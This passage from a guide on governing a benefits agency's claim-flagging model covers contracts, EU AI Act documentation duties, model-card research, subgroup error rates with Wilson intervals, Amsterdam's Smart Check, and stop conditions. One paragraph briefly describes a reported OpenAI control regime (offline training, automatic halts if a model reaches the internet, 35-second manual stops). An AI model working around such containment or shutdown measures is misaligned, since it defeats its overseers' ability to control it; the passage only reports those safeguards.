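| The supplier may not use claimants' data to train other products | Contract, with a right to inspect and a penalty | The agency can't see most of what happens inside the supplier |
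| Managers may not judge caseworkers by how many flags they release | Nothing | The agency may never find out unless a caseworker complains |

Writing "nothing" in an official record is uncomfortable, but it shows the head of claims what to fix. Here the agency could remove individual release counts from managers' reports, which would limit access instead of relying on managers' goodwill. Without the column, a reader would probably assume that all four prohibitions were equally firm.

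Software limits are usually the firmest of these, but they can also block legitimate work. If the document store goes down, caseworkers can't open any papers, so the limit stops them from refusing even an obviously invalid claim. The agency therefore needs a way to lift the limit temporarily, with a named approver and an expiry date, as in Mavračić's format.

Known limits also need to be specific. "The model may be less accurate for some claimants" is almost certainly true of every model, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The agency could instead write that the supplier's test data included only 40 claims from people with no fixed address, too few for a useful error rate. It could then record that claims from this group therefore go straight to a caseworker without a score. A limit that leads to no action may still be worth recording, but the agency should explain why it accepted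 it.

### What EU law requires suppliers to document

The agency needs the supplier's help to state these limits. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, to produce technical documentation and instructions for use.

Article 11 requires the supplier to prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

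- the intended purpose, the version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom deployers will use the system
- where the training data came from and how the supplier selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the testing methods and measures, with dated and signed test reports
- the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
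- the arrangements for human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management and monitoring after sale.

This would answer most of the benefits agency's questions, but the file Article 11 requires is meant for regulators and the bodies that assess products before sale. The article gives the agency no right to see it. An agency that wants the signed test reports should ask for them in the contract.

The agency does receive the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the supplier measured, and known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks. They must also cover human oversight, maintenance, how to interpret the output and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Article 13 doesn't require a list of prohibited uses. But Article 26 obliges deployers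 to take measures to follow the instructions when using the system, so a prohibition has more legal force if the supplier includes it in the instructions.

The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers sales materials as well as technical documents. If the supplier promises in a brochure to "uncover fraudsters" but describes a tool for sorting claims in the instructions, the brochure also counts as evidence of what the supplier intended, and the agency should keep a copy.

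If the supplier built its product on a general-purpose model, the documentation starts with that model's developer. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps these developers meet their duties under the Act. Developers who sign it commit, under its transparency chapter, to complete a standard form, keep it current, and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, its licence, its intended or restricted uses, how it was trained and on what kinds of data, and the computing power and energy used in training. It also includes the acceptable use policy, or a statement that none exists.

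Companies that build on the model receive only part of this information. The figures on computing power and energy, for instance, go only to the authorities. If a company needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, the developer should normally supply it within 14 days of a request. The chapter exempts free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a supplier that builds on a smaller open model may receive only what the developer chose to publish.

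### What developers publish in practice

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, although the developer may not release its training data or code. The researchers looked for model cards, safety information, licences and acceptable use policies, which list prohibited uses.

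| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues looked for safety information by searching the cards for keywords in categories from NIST's work on the risks of generative AI. A model counts towards a category if its card contains at least one of that category's keywords. By this measure, 288 cards mentioned information security, 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and 183 mentioned harmful bias. Harmful bias matters most to a benefits agency, but only 37% of the models' cards mentioned it.

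A keyword search works well for comparing 500 documents consistently, but it measures whether a card mentions a subject, not what information the card gives about it. A card with the results of a careful bias test and a card with only the warning "this model may be biased" could both count. A card that uses "bias" only for a type of neural network parameter might also count, depending on how strictly the search matched words. A developer who put the safety results in a separate report could score low despite having done more work. The 75.2% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of cards with useful safety information than as an estimate of that share.

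The researchers' own reading of the cards supports this. They found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers and omit the test method, the failures developers observed and the conditions under which safety gets worse. Many cards also omit whether the developer trained the model on another model's output, so a buyer can't tell where some of the model's behaviour comes from.

Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords in a model's card. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. Since all 500 models are popular, the study doesn't show whether obscure models have worse cards, though that seems likely.

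*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) is a close reading of far fewer cards. It draws 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and other material, including three documentation frameworks, and checks which of them ten model cards meet. All ten cards explain the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Six contain some assessment of the risks of using the model. None describes how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, although many of the guidelines ask for this. Overall, the paper finds that developers emphasise capability and reliability and neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

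Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages. If anything, the sample should make developers look better than they are, because five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had singled out as good examples. But some of the gaps may not be the developers' fault, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know, for example, how often an agency's caseworkers will overrule a flag.

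### Why permissive licences undercut use policies

Some of the prohibitions on the benefits model might come from the developer of the underlying model. The developer's acceptable use policy could, for example, forbid automated decisions about welfare. Chae and colleagues argue that many such policies have little legal force because of the licences accompanying the models.

The argument starts from the fact that 61.4% of the 500 models have permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences come from open-source software and give everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, doesn't allow them to exclude any field of activity. Apache 2.0 doesn't explicitly forbid a separate use policy, but it grants its rights unconditionally and has its own complete list of conditions for redistribution. On this view, a developer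 who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and then posts a list of prohibited uses has already given up the right to prohibit them.

A use policy also generally needs the user's consent, or at least clear notice, whereas a copyright licence can take effect without the user accepting it. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and most model cards don't mention a use policy at all. Even where a policy is binding, the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies.

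The researchers didn't count the usage policy Alibaba has announced for its Qwen models, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the 500 models, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share with a use policy, from 21.2% to about 40%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many models have a policy that a downloader would know about.

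The paper proposes licences written for open-weight models that include the use restrictions, as Meta's Llama licence does. This would remove the conflict between the documents, but monitoring would still be difficult. The paper also raises the possibility that copyright doesn't protect model weights at all. In that case a custom licence would have to work as a contract, and the developer would again need to show that the user had agreed. This is a position paper, and its legal argument is plausible but largely untested in court.

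The benefits agency can copy any upstream restriction it cares about into its supplier contract and its rules for staff, without waiting for a court to decide whether the restriction is enforceable. It should also ask the supplier whether the underlying model's terms allow the agency's use, because even a policy with doubtful legal force can lead to an expensive dispute.

### The US dispute over model cards in health software

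US health care has faced the practical question of whether governments should make model cards compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 made a new standard for decision-support tools the only option after 31 December 2024 (ONC, 2024).

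From January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from a website on AI and medicine, summarises them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The attributes also included the tool's intended role in a decision, such as whether it informs a clinician or replaces part of the clinician's work. This is close to the part of a good purpose statement that sets out what the tool "may and may not settle". Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that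 the duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software.

ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove these requirements, along with much of the rest of the certification programme. It finalised the change in October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, although three of the rule's amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date the model card and risk management requirements end.

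In the final rule, ONC argues generally that lighter requirements give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and that easier certification brings more competition and choice. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three specific reasons for dropping the model cards. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the proposal, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, a summary by another law firm, Reed Smith.

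According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some answered the point about clinicians by arguing that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned that less clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and raise liability costs, and suggested that if the rules needed changing, ONC should design a risk-based transparency framework. The trial lawyers' association (AAJ, 2026) argued that the proposal would end key protections against AI errors in medical decisions.

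The American Hospital Association also objected to losing the model cards and to a plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, TechTarget reported. ONC scaled back much of its proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34 and keeping basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it removed the model card requirements completely. The EHR Association (2026), the software developers' trade group, welcomed several of the adjustments but did not mention model cards.

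The opponents have the better argument about readers. How often people open a document is a poor measure of its value when one reading can affect thousands of patients. If a hospital committee opens a card once, sees that the developer never tested the tool on children, and keeps the tool out of the children's ward, the usage statistics show a single view. But this doesn't show that many committees used the cards, and a survey of hospital purchasing teams would have been a better test than either side's assumptions. ONC could also have required developers to give the information to hospitals without requiring them to display the cards to clinicians. That would have met its objection about bedside use and preserved most of what the opponents wanted.

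The cost argument is hard to assess from the published total. Pennic reports savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing indefinitely, but this figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. Hospitals that still want the information will also each have to negotiate for it, which moves some of the cost to them.

Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum. That rule addresses unfair treatment, so a tool that works equally badly for everyone could presumably comply with it.

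Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) offers sample contract clauses and a checklist to complete before buying, partly in response to the narrower federal rules. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power. Runquist includes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. The benefits agency has more bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for the test reports, the known limits and notice of every new version.

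## Reporting errors for each affected group, with their uncertainty

The known limits in the delivery record should include the model's error rates for each group it affects, because a single accuracy figure can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the benefits agency rechecks all of one week's claims and gets these results:

| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claims | 170 | 8,800 | 8,970 |
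| Claims with a problem | 830 | 200 | 1,030 |

The model classifies 9,630 of the 10,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 96.3%. But suppose 80 of the sound claims come from people who need an interpreter, and the model wrongly flags 8 of them, or 10%. It wrongly flags only 1.8% of the other sound claims (162 of 8,890). Even if an update made the model flag all 80, its overall accuracy would fall only to 95.6%.

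*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the lowest detection rate a group could have, given the overall rate. If a model detects a share $S$ of all cases and a group makes up a share $x$ of them, the model could detect as few as $1 - (1 - S)/x$ of that group's cases. One chest X-ray product detected an average of 84% of cases across published results in which 47% of patients were women, so it could have detected only 66% of women's cases. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the detection rate could be zero. These are the lowest rates consistent with the overall figure, not observed results.

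### Choosing the error that matters to claimants

If a flag counts as a "positive", the false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the model flags, here 170 of 8,970, or 1.9%. The false negative rate is the share of claims with a problem that the model clears, here 200 of 1,030, or 19%.

The false positive rate matters most to claimants because it is the chance that someone with a valid claim has to wait for the money. The agency's finance director may care more about the false negative rate, but claimants have some interest in it too, since anyone overpaid may have to repay the money.

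A third figure, the false discovery rate, is the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 170 of 1,000, or 17%. It is useful to caseworkers, who see only flagged claims, but claimants can't learn from it how likely the model is to flag a sound claim. To choose a rate, the agency should decide which harm it is worried about, then divide the number of people who suffered that harm by the number who could have.

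The record should also define each rate in words, because suppliers label them differently. If the supplier's model predicts "eligible" instead of "needs checking", a delayed sound claim counts as a false negative rather than a false positive. An agency that copied the supplier's false positive rate into its record would report the wrong error.

### The Wilson interval

A flag delays a payment, but a refusal is worse, so the agency also needs to know how often eligible people are refused. Suppose independent staff review about six weeks of wrongly flagged claims. They find that caseworkers refused 80 of the 1,000 eligible claimants in Group A, who don't need an interpreter, and 4 of the 50 in Group B, who do.

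Both rates are 8%, so it is tempting to write that the process treats the groups equally. But one more wrong refusal would raise group B's rate by two percentage points and group A's by only a tenth of a point. A confidence interval expresses this difference as a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for small groups and low error rates:

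$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of people who could have suffered the error, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For group B, $p$ is 0.08 and $n$ is 50:

- The denominator is 1 + 3.84/50 = 1.077.
- The centre of the interval is (0.08 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.110.
- The distance from the centre to each end is 1.96 × √(0.00147 + 0.00038)/1.077 = 0.078.

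Group B's interval therefore runs from about 3.2% to 18.8%. The same steps for group A give about 6.5% to 9.8%. The "95%" means that if the agency repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The simpler textbook formula, $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, would give group B an interval of 0.5% to 15.5%, and that upper limit is too low. The formula fails if the test finds no errors, because the interval then has zero width. With no errors in 50 cases, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 7.1%.

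The agency could put the result in its record like this:

> Among eligible claimants whose claims the model flagged, caseworkers wrongly refused 80 of 1,000 who did not need an interpreter (8%, 95% interval 6.5% to 9.8%) and 4 of 50 who needed one (8%, 95% interval 3.2% to 18.8%). This test is too small to show whether the two groups are wrongly refused at the same rate. Until it includes 300 claimants who need an interpreter, a second caseworker will check every refusal in that group.

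Comparing the groups directly requires an interval for the difference between them. A standard method for combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range from about 5 points lower in group B to 11 points higher.

### How many more cases group B needs

If group B's measured rate stays at 8%, its interval narrows as the test grows:

| Eligible claimants in group B | Wrongly refused | 95% interval |
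|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 300 | 24 | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| 500 | 40 | 5.9% to 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5% to 9.8% |

How narrow the interval needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the head of claims would change the process if group B's error rate were 12%, one and a half times group A's. To rule out a rate that high, the agency needs about 300 group B cases, 250 more than it has. Collecting them at 50 every six weeks would take another 30 weeks, so drawing them from the archive would be better, as long as the model and the process were the same when those claims were handled.

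This calculation assumes that the true rate is 8%. If it is 12%, the agency would need roughly 800 group B cases for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference from group A. Some groups will never be that large, and for them the agency may have to rely on extra checks instead of statistics.

The uncertainty of an error rate depends on the rate's denominator, which can be much smaller than the group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, reports a detection rate of 67% for 42 people of unknown gender, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 were cases the system should have detected.

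Few published evaluations report errors by group with their uncertainty. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology AI. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave results for such groups. They found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by group. In hiring, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of fairness results gave no measure of variability. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on clinical models and found that fairness measures rarely came with confidence intervals. An agency that wants intervals will probably have to ask its supplier for them, or at least for the counts, from which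 it can quickly calculate them.

### Which groups to report

The agency should start with the groups that discrimination law protects and add any others it identified in its impact assessment, such as people who need an interpreter or have no fixed address. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, so that no one can drop groups with poor results.

Groups overlap, so a model could treat women and migrants acceptably on average but treat migrant women badly. Testing every combination leaves few people in each. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and two categories of disability make 120 combinations, so the 1,050 people in the test would average about nine per combination. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics they combine. These limits are practical, but they remove the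 smallest groups from the results, so the record should list the combinations that were too small to test.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an agency calculates separate 95% intervals for 20 groups, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. Separate intervals don't by themselves give a joint guarantee (*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, 2026). One remedy is to use a higher confidence level for each interval, but with 20 groups this would widen group B's interval to about 2% to 27%. The agency would do better to name three or four main comparisons in advance and treat any other surprising result as a reason to collect new data.

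Often the agency doesn't know who belongs to a group. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had this problem with a live model used to detect fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP tests a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it. Too few of the claimants the model had marked as high-risk had answered, so the DWP tested only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It couldn't test combinations of characteristics either.

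The 70% rule is reasonable, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But eight untested characteristics are a large gap, and the DWP still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", partly because of other safeguards, including a human decision on every high-risk request. The DWP's tests found that the model referred some age groups and non-UK nationals more often, although those referrals were not correct more often. It said it would retrain the model. Its February 2024 analysis had also found significant disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for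 discrimination".

The benefits agency could ask a random sample of claimants to answer voluntary questions, and promise that caseworkers won't see the answers. It could also look for bias without group data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a tool that searches for clusters of cases that an algorithm treats unusually. The test used a profile that the Dutch student finance agency had applied to students. Someone still has to work out who is in each cluster and whether the difference in treatment is unjustified.

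### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, the variation that comes from which cases happened to be in the test. It assumes that the agency drew the cases at random from the people it wants to describe and knows the correct answer for each one.

The answers used to score a model may be biased. Matos and colleagues cite a US model that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the costs reflected unequal access to care. A benefits agency has the same problem if it treats old caseworker decisions as the truth. If caseworkers used to refuse valid claims from people who needed an interpreter, the test will count the model's flags on similar claims as correct. Adding more old decisions would narrow the interval around the error rate without correcting the bias.

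It is better to have two experienced people independently decide the same random sample of claims, without seeing the flag or the earlier decision, and to record how often they disagree. The DWP partly does this in its live service by mixing high-risk requests with a control group and not telling staff which requests the model referred.

The choice of definition can also affect a result more than sampling error does, and a confidence interval doesn't show this. Wilson, Kang and colleagues reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. The test was so large that the interval for the average ratio between the groups' selection rates ran only from 0.759 to 0.768. But discrimination occurred in 55% of the screening scenarios if it is defined as a ratio below 0.8, and in 21% if the cut-off is 0.666, which is also defensible.

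The record should therefore state what the interval excludes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators list the sources of uncertainty they considered and those they left out. For a model about to be deployed, the most important omission is often the difference between test cases and live ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, and then found different bias in live use. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges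 in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the journalists had to trust the city's figures and that the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own results.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with real errors. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, using a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

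*Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, lists many safeguards, including a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, staff training, and instructions against trusting the model too much. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because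 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on the choice of error rate:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
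| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fared worse by the second measure. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the fourth measure, the false positive rate, fits the harm better because it counts only people who could have been wrongly flagged. It showed a gap of about 70%. When groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, an imperfect model can't equalise all of these rates at once, so an agency has to choose which to equalise and should record why.

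The city also found that applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones, and that men were more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. It ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, roughly the opposite pattern.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past application counted in training. It gave less weight to applications that had warranted investigation if they came from people with non-Western nationalities, and more if they came from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city hadn't tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights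 advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting wouldn't guarantee fairness for people with overlapping identities, such as migrant women.

In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

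Lighthouse gives the 22% without a confidence interval, and chance may explain some of it. If the pilot had scored 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 22% and 18% of them, the interval for the difference would run from almost zero to about 8 percentage points. The live applicants also differed from the training cases. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse suggests that the cut-off was therefore too low. If so, that would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed the problem by raising the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

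Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its aims and a wrong flag could lead to a home visit. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping also meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city could perhaps have continued testing without consequences for applicants by letting the model score applications in the background while investigators rechecked a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

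The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the claim that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it omits the pilot results. The benefits agency could avoid this by dating each error rate in its delivery record, labelling it "test" or "live", and naming the person who must replace the test figures once live ones exist.

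## Writing fallbacks, stop conditions and a retirement plan

Amsterdam's pilot ended because the official in charge saw poor results and decided to stop it. An agency can make much of that decision in advance. Its delivery record can specify which results will stop the model, how staff will handle claims without it, and how the agency will eventually retire it. OMB requires part of this from federal agencies. They must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that isn't performing at an appropriate level, and must stop using it if they can't properly mitigate the risk.

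### The parts of a stop condition

A stop condition such as "We will suspend the model if serious problems arise" isn't much use, because managers with a backlog will rarely agree that a problem is serious. A usable stop condition has six parts.

| Part | Entry for the benefits model | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sound claims that the model flagged, among 200 random claims that caseworkers decide again without seeing the flag | Staff argue about which figures count |
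| Frequency | Every week, with the result by noon on Friday | A fault lasts until somebody happens to look |
| Threshold | 9 or more of the 200 | Every bad result leads to a negotiation |
| Who acts | The duty manager, or a named deputy | Everyone waits for someone more senior |
| Speed | Within two hours of the result | The suspension waits for the next management meeting |
| Restart | The head of claims and the independent reviewer, jointly | Whoever is under most pressure turns the model back on |

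The duty manager needs only the number to suspend the system. Restarting it takes judgement, and the head of claims has an interest in a faster service, so the entry requires a second person.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a structure for controls on AI agents that resembles Mavračić's policy cards but also requires every control to specify its evidence and an accountable owner. The table above doesn't specify evidence, so the agency should add a requirement that the duty manager record the times of the result and the suspension. Without those times, nobody can check afterwards whether the two-hour limit was met.

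### Working out the threshold

Suppose the agency accepts that the model will wrongly flag 2% of all claims, or 200 a week, slightly more than the 170 it found when it rechecked a full week. A random sample of 200 claims should then contain about four wrong flags. Some samples will contain more by chance, so a threshold of five would stop a healthy model constantly. If $p$ is the true error rate and $X$ is the number of errors in the sample, the chance of reaching nine is:

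$$P(X \ge 9) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

With $p$ at 0.02, the chance of an alarm in any week is 2.0%, or about one false alarm a year. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 6%, the chance rises to 85%, so the agency would probably catch the fault with the first weekly sample.

At 6%, the model wrongly delays 600 households a week, 400 more than the agency accepted. The last column below shows how many extra households the model delays on average before a sample reaches the threshold. These figures hold if the fault starts at the beginning of a week and the agency acts as soon as that week's sample is complete.

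| Threshold | False alarms, share of weeks | False alarms a year | Chance of catching 6% in one week | Extra households delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.9% | 5.6 | 96% | 417 |
| 8 | 4.9% | 2.6 | 92% | 436 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 85% | 469 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.4 | 77% | 522 |
| 11 | 0.3% | 0.1 | 66% | 607 |

Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 would spare about 50 households a delay each time a fault like this occurs, but it would cause four or five more false alarms every year. That is worthwhile only if serious faults are common or false alarms cause very little disruption. Raising the threshold to 11 would nearly eliminate false alarms but delay about 140 more households per fault.

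Smaller faults can do more harm because they take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 3%, a weekly sample has a 15% chance of reaching nine errors. The agency would take nearly seven weeks on average to notice, and by then the model would have delayed about 670 extra households, more than with the larger fault.

The sample is weak here because only about 20 of its 200 claims are flagged, and only flagged claims can contain this error. If caseworkers rechecked 200 flagged claims instead, with a threshold that gave equally few false alarms, they would catch the rise to 3% in roughly two weeks out of three. But they would miss mistakes among the 9,000 claims that the model clears, so the agency would ideally take both samples. Each sample takes two caseworkers' time, at 100 claims a week per person. Neither sample helps much with the smallest groups. A random sample of 200 would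 include only one or two people who need an interpreter, so the agency should keep the second check on refusals for that group.

### Automatic and human triggers

A program that counted flags could catch the larger fault sooner. At a 6% error rate, the model would flag about 1,400 claims a week instead of 1,000, or 280 each working day instead of 200. The program could raise an alarm on the first day, after about 80 extra wrong flags. But the count wouldn't show whether the flags were wrong. A rent increase in April might also raise it, by bringing in hundreds of claims with missing papers, which the model should flag. And the program would miss an update that changed which claims the model flagged but not how many.

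Koch proposes automating the enforcement of a control while a system runs when the harm is hard to undo, the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, and little social or ethical judgement is necessary. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a rule that a person must approve orders above €5,000 easily meets these criteria, while a rule that supplier rankings must be fair does not. Koch presents this as a design method and hasn't tested it on real deployments, but the criteria are useful for stop conditions too. A program can check every minute whether version 4.2 is running, but someone has to read a claimant's papers to decide whether a flag was wrong.

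OpenAI uses both kinds of trigger in its research. It described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A person can also order a stop, after which research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds. That speed makes sense when a model may be acting on outside systems. The benefits agency pays claims in a daily run, so stopping its model in 35 seconds instead of two hours would rarely help a claimant unless the run was about to start.

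An automatic trigger should lead to an action the agency can easily reverse. For example, when the flag count jumps, the program could page the duty manager and let payments go ahead despite the day's new flags until the manager has looked at a few of them.

### Suspending less than the whole model

The agency also has to decide what a suspension switches off. Without the model, its caseworkers can decide only 3,000 claims a week, so a week of full suspension would leave 7,000 claims waiting. The backlog would average 3,500 claims over the seven days, which adds up to about 24,500 days of waiting. A week of the 6% fault delays 400 extra households by 14 days each, or 5,600 days in total. Fully suspending the model for this fault would therefore cause much more waiting than leaving it on.

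It would be better to stop only the hold on payment, which is the part that does the harm. The agency would pay flagged claims at once and have caseworkers check them afterwards. This creates no backlog, but the agency would pay about 830 claims a week that have some problem, and some households might have to repay money they had already spent. The agency should therefore limit how long this arrangement can last.

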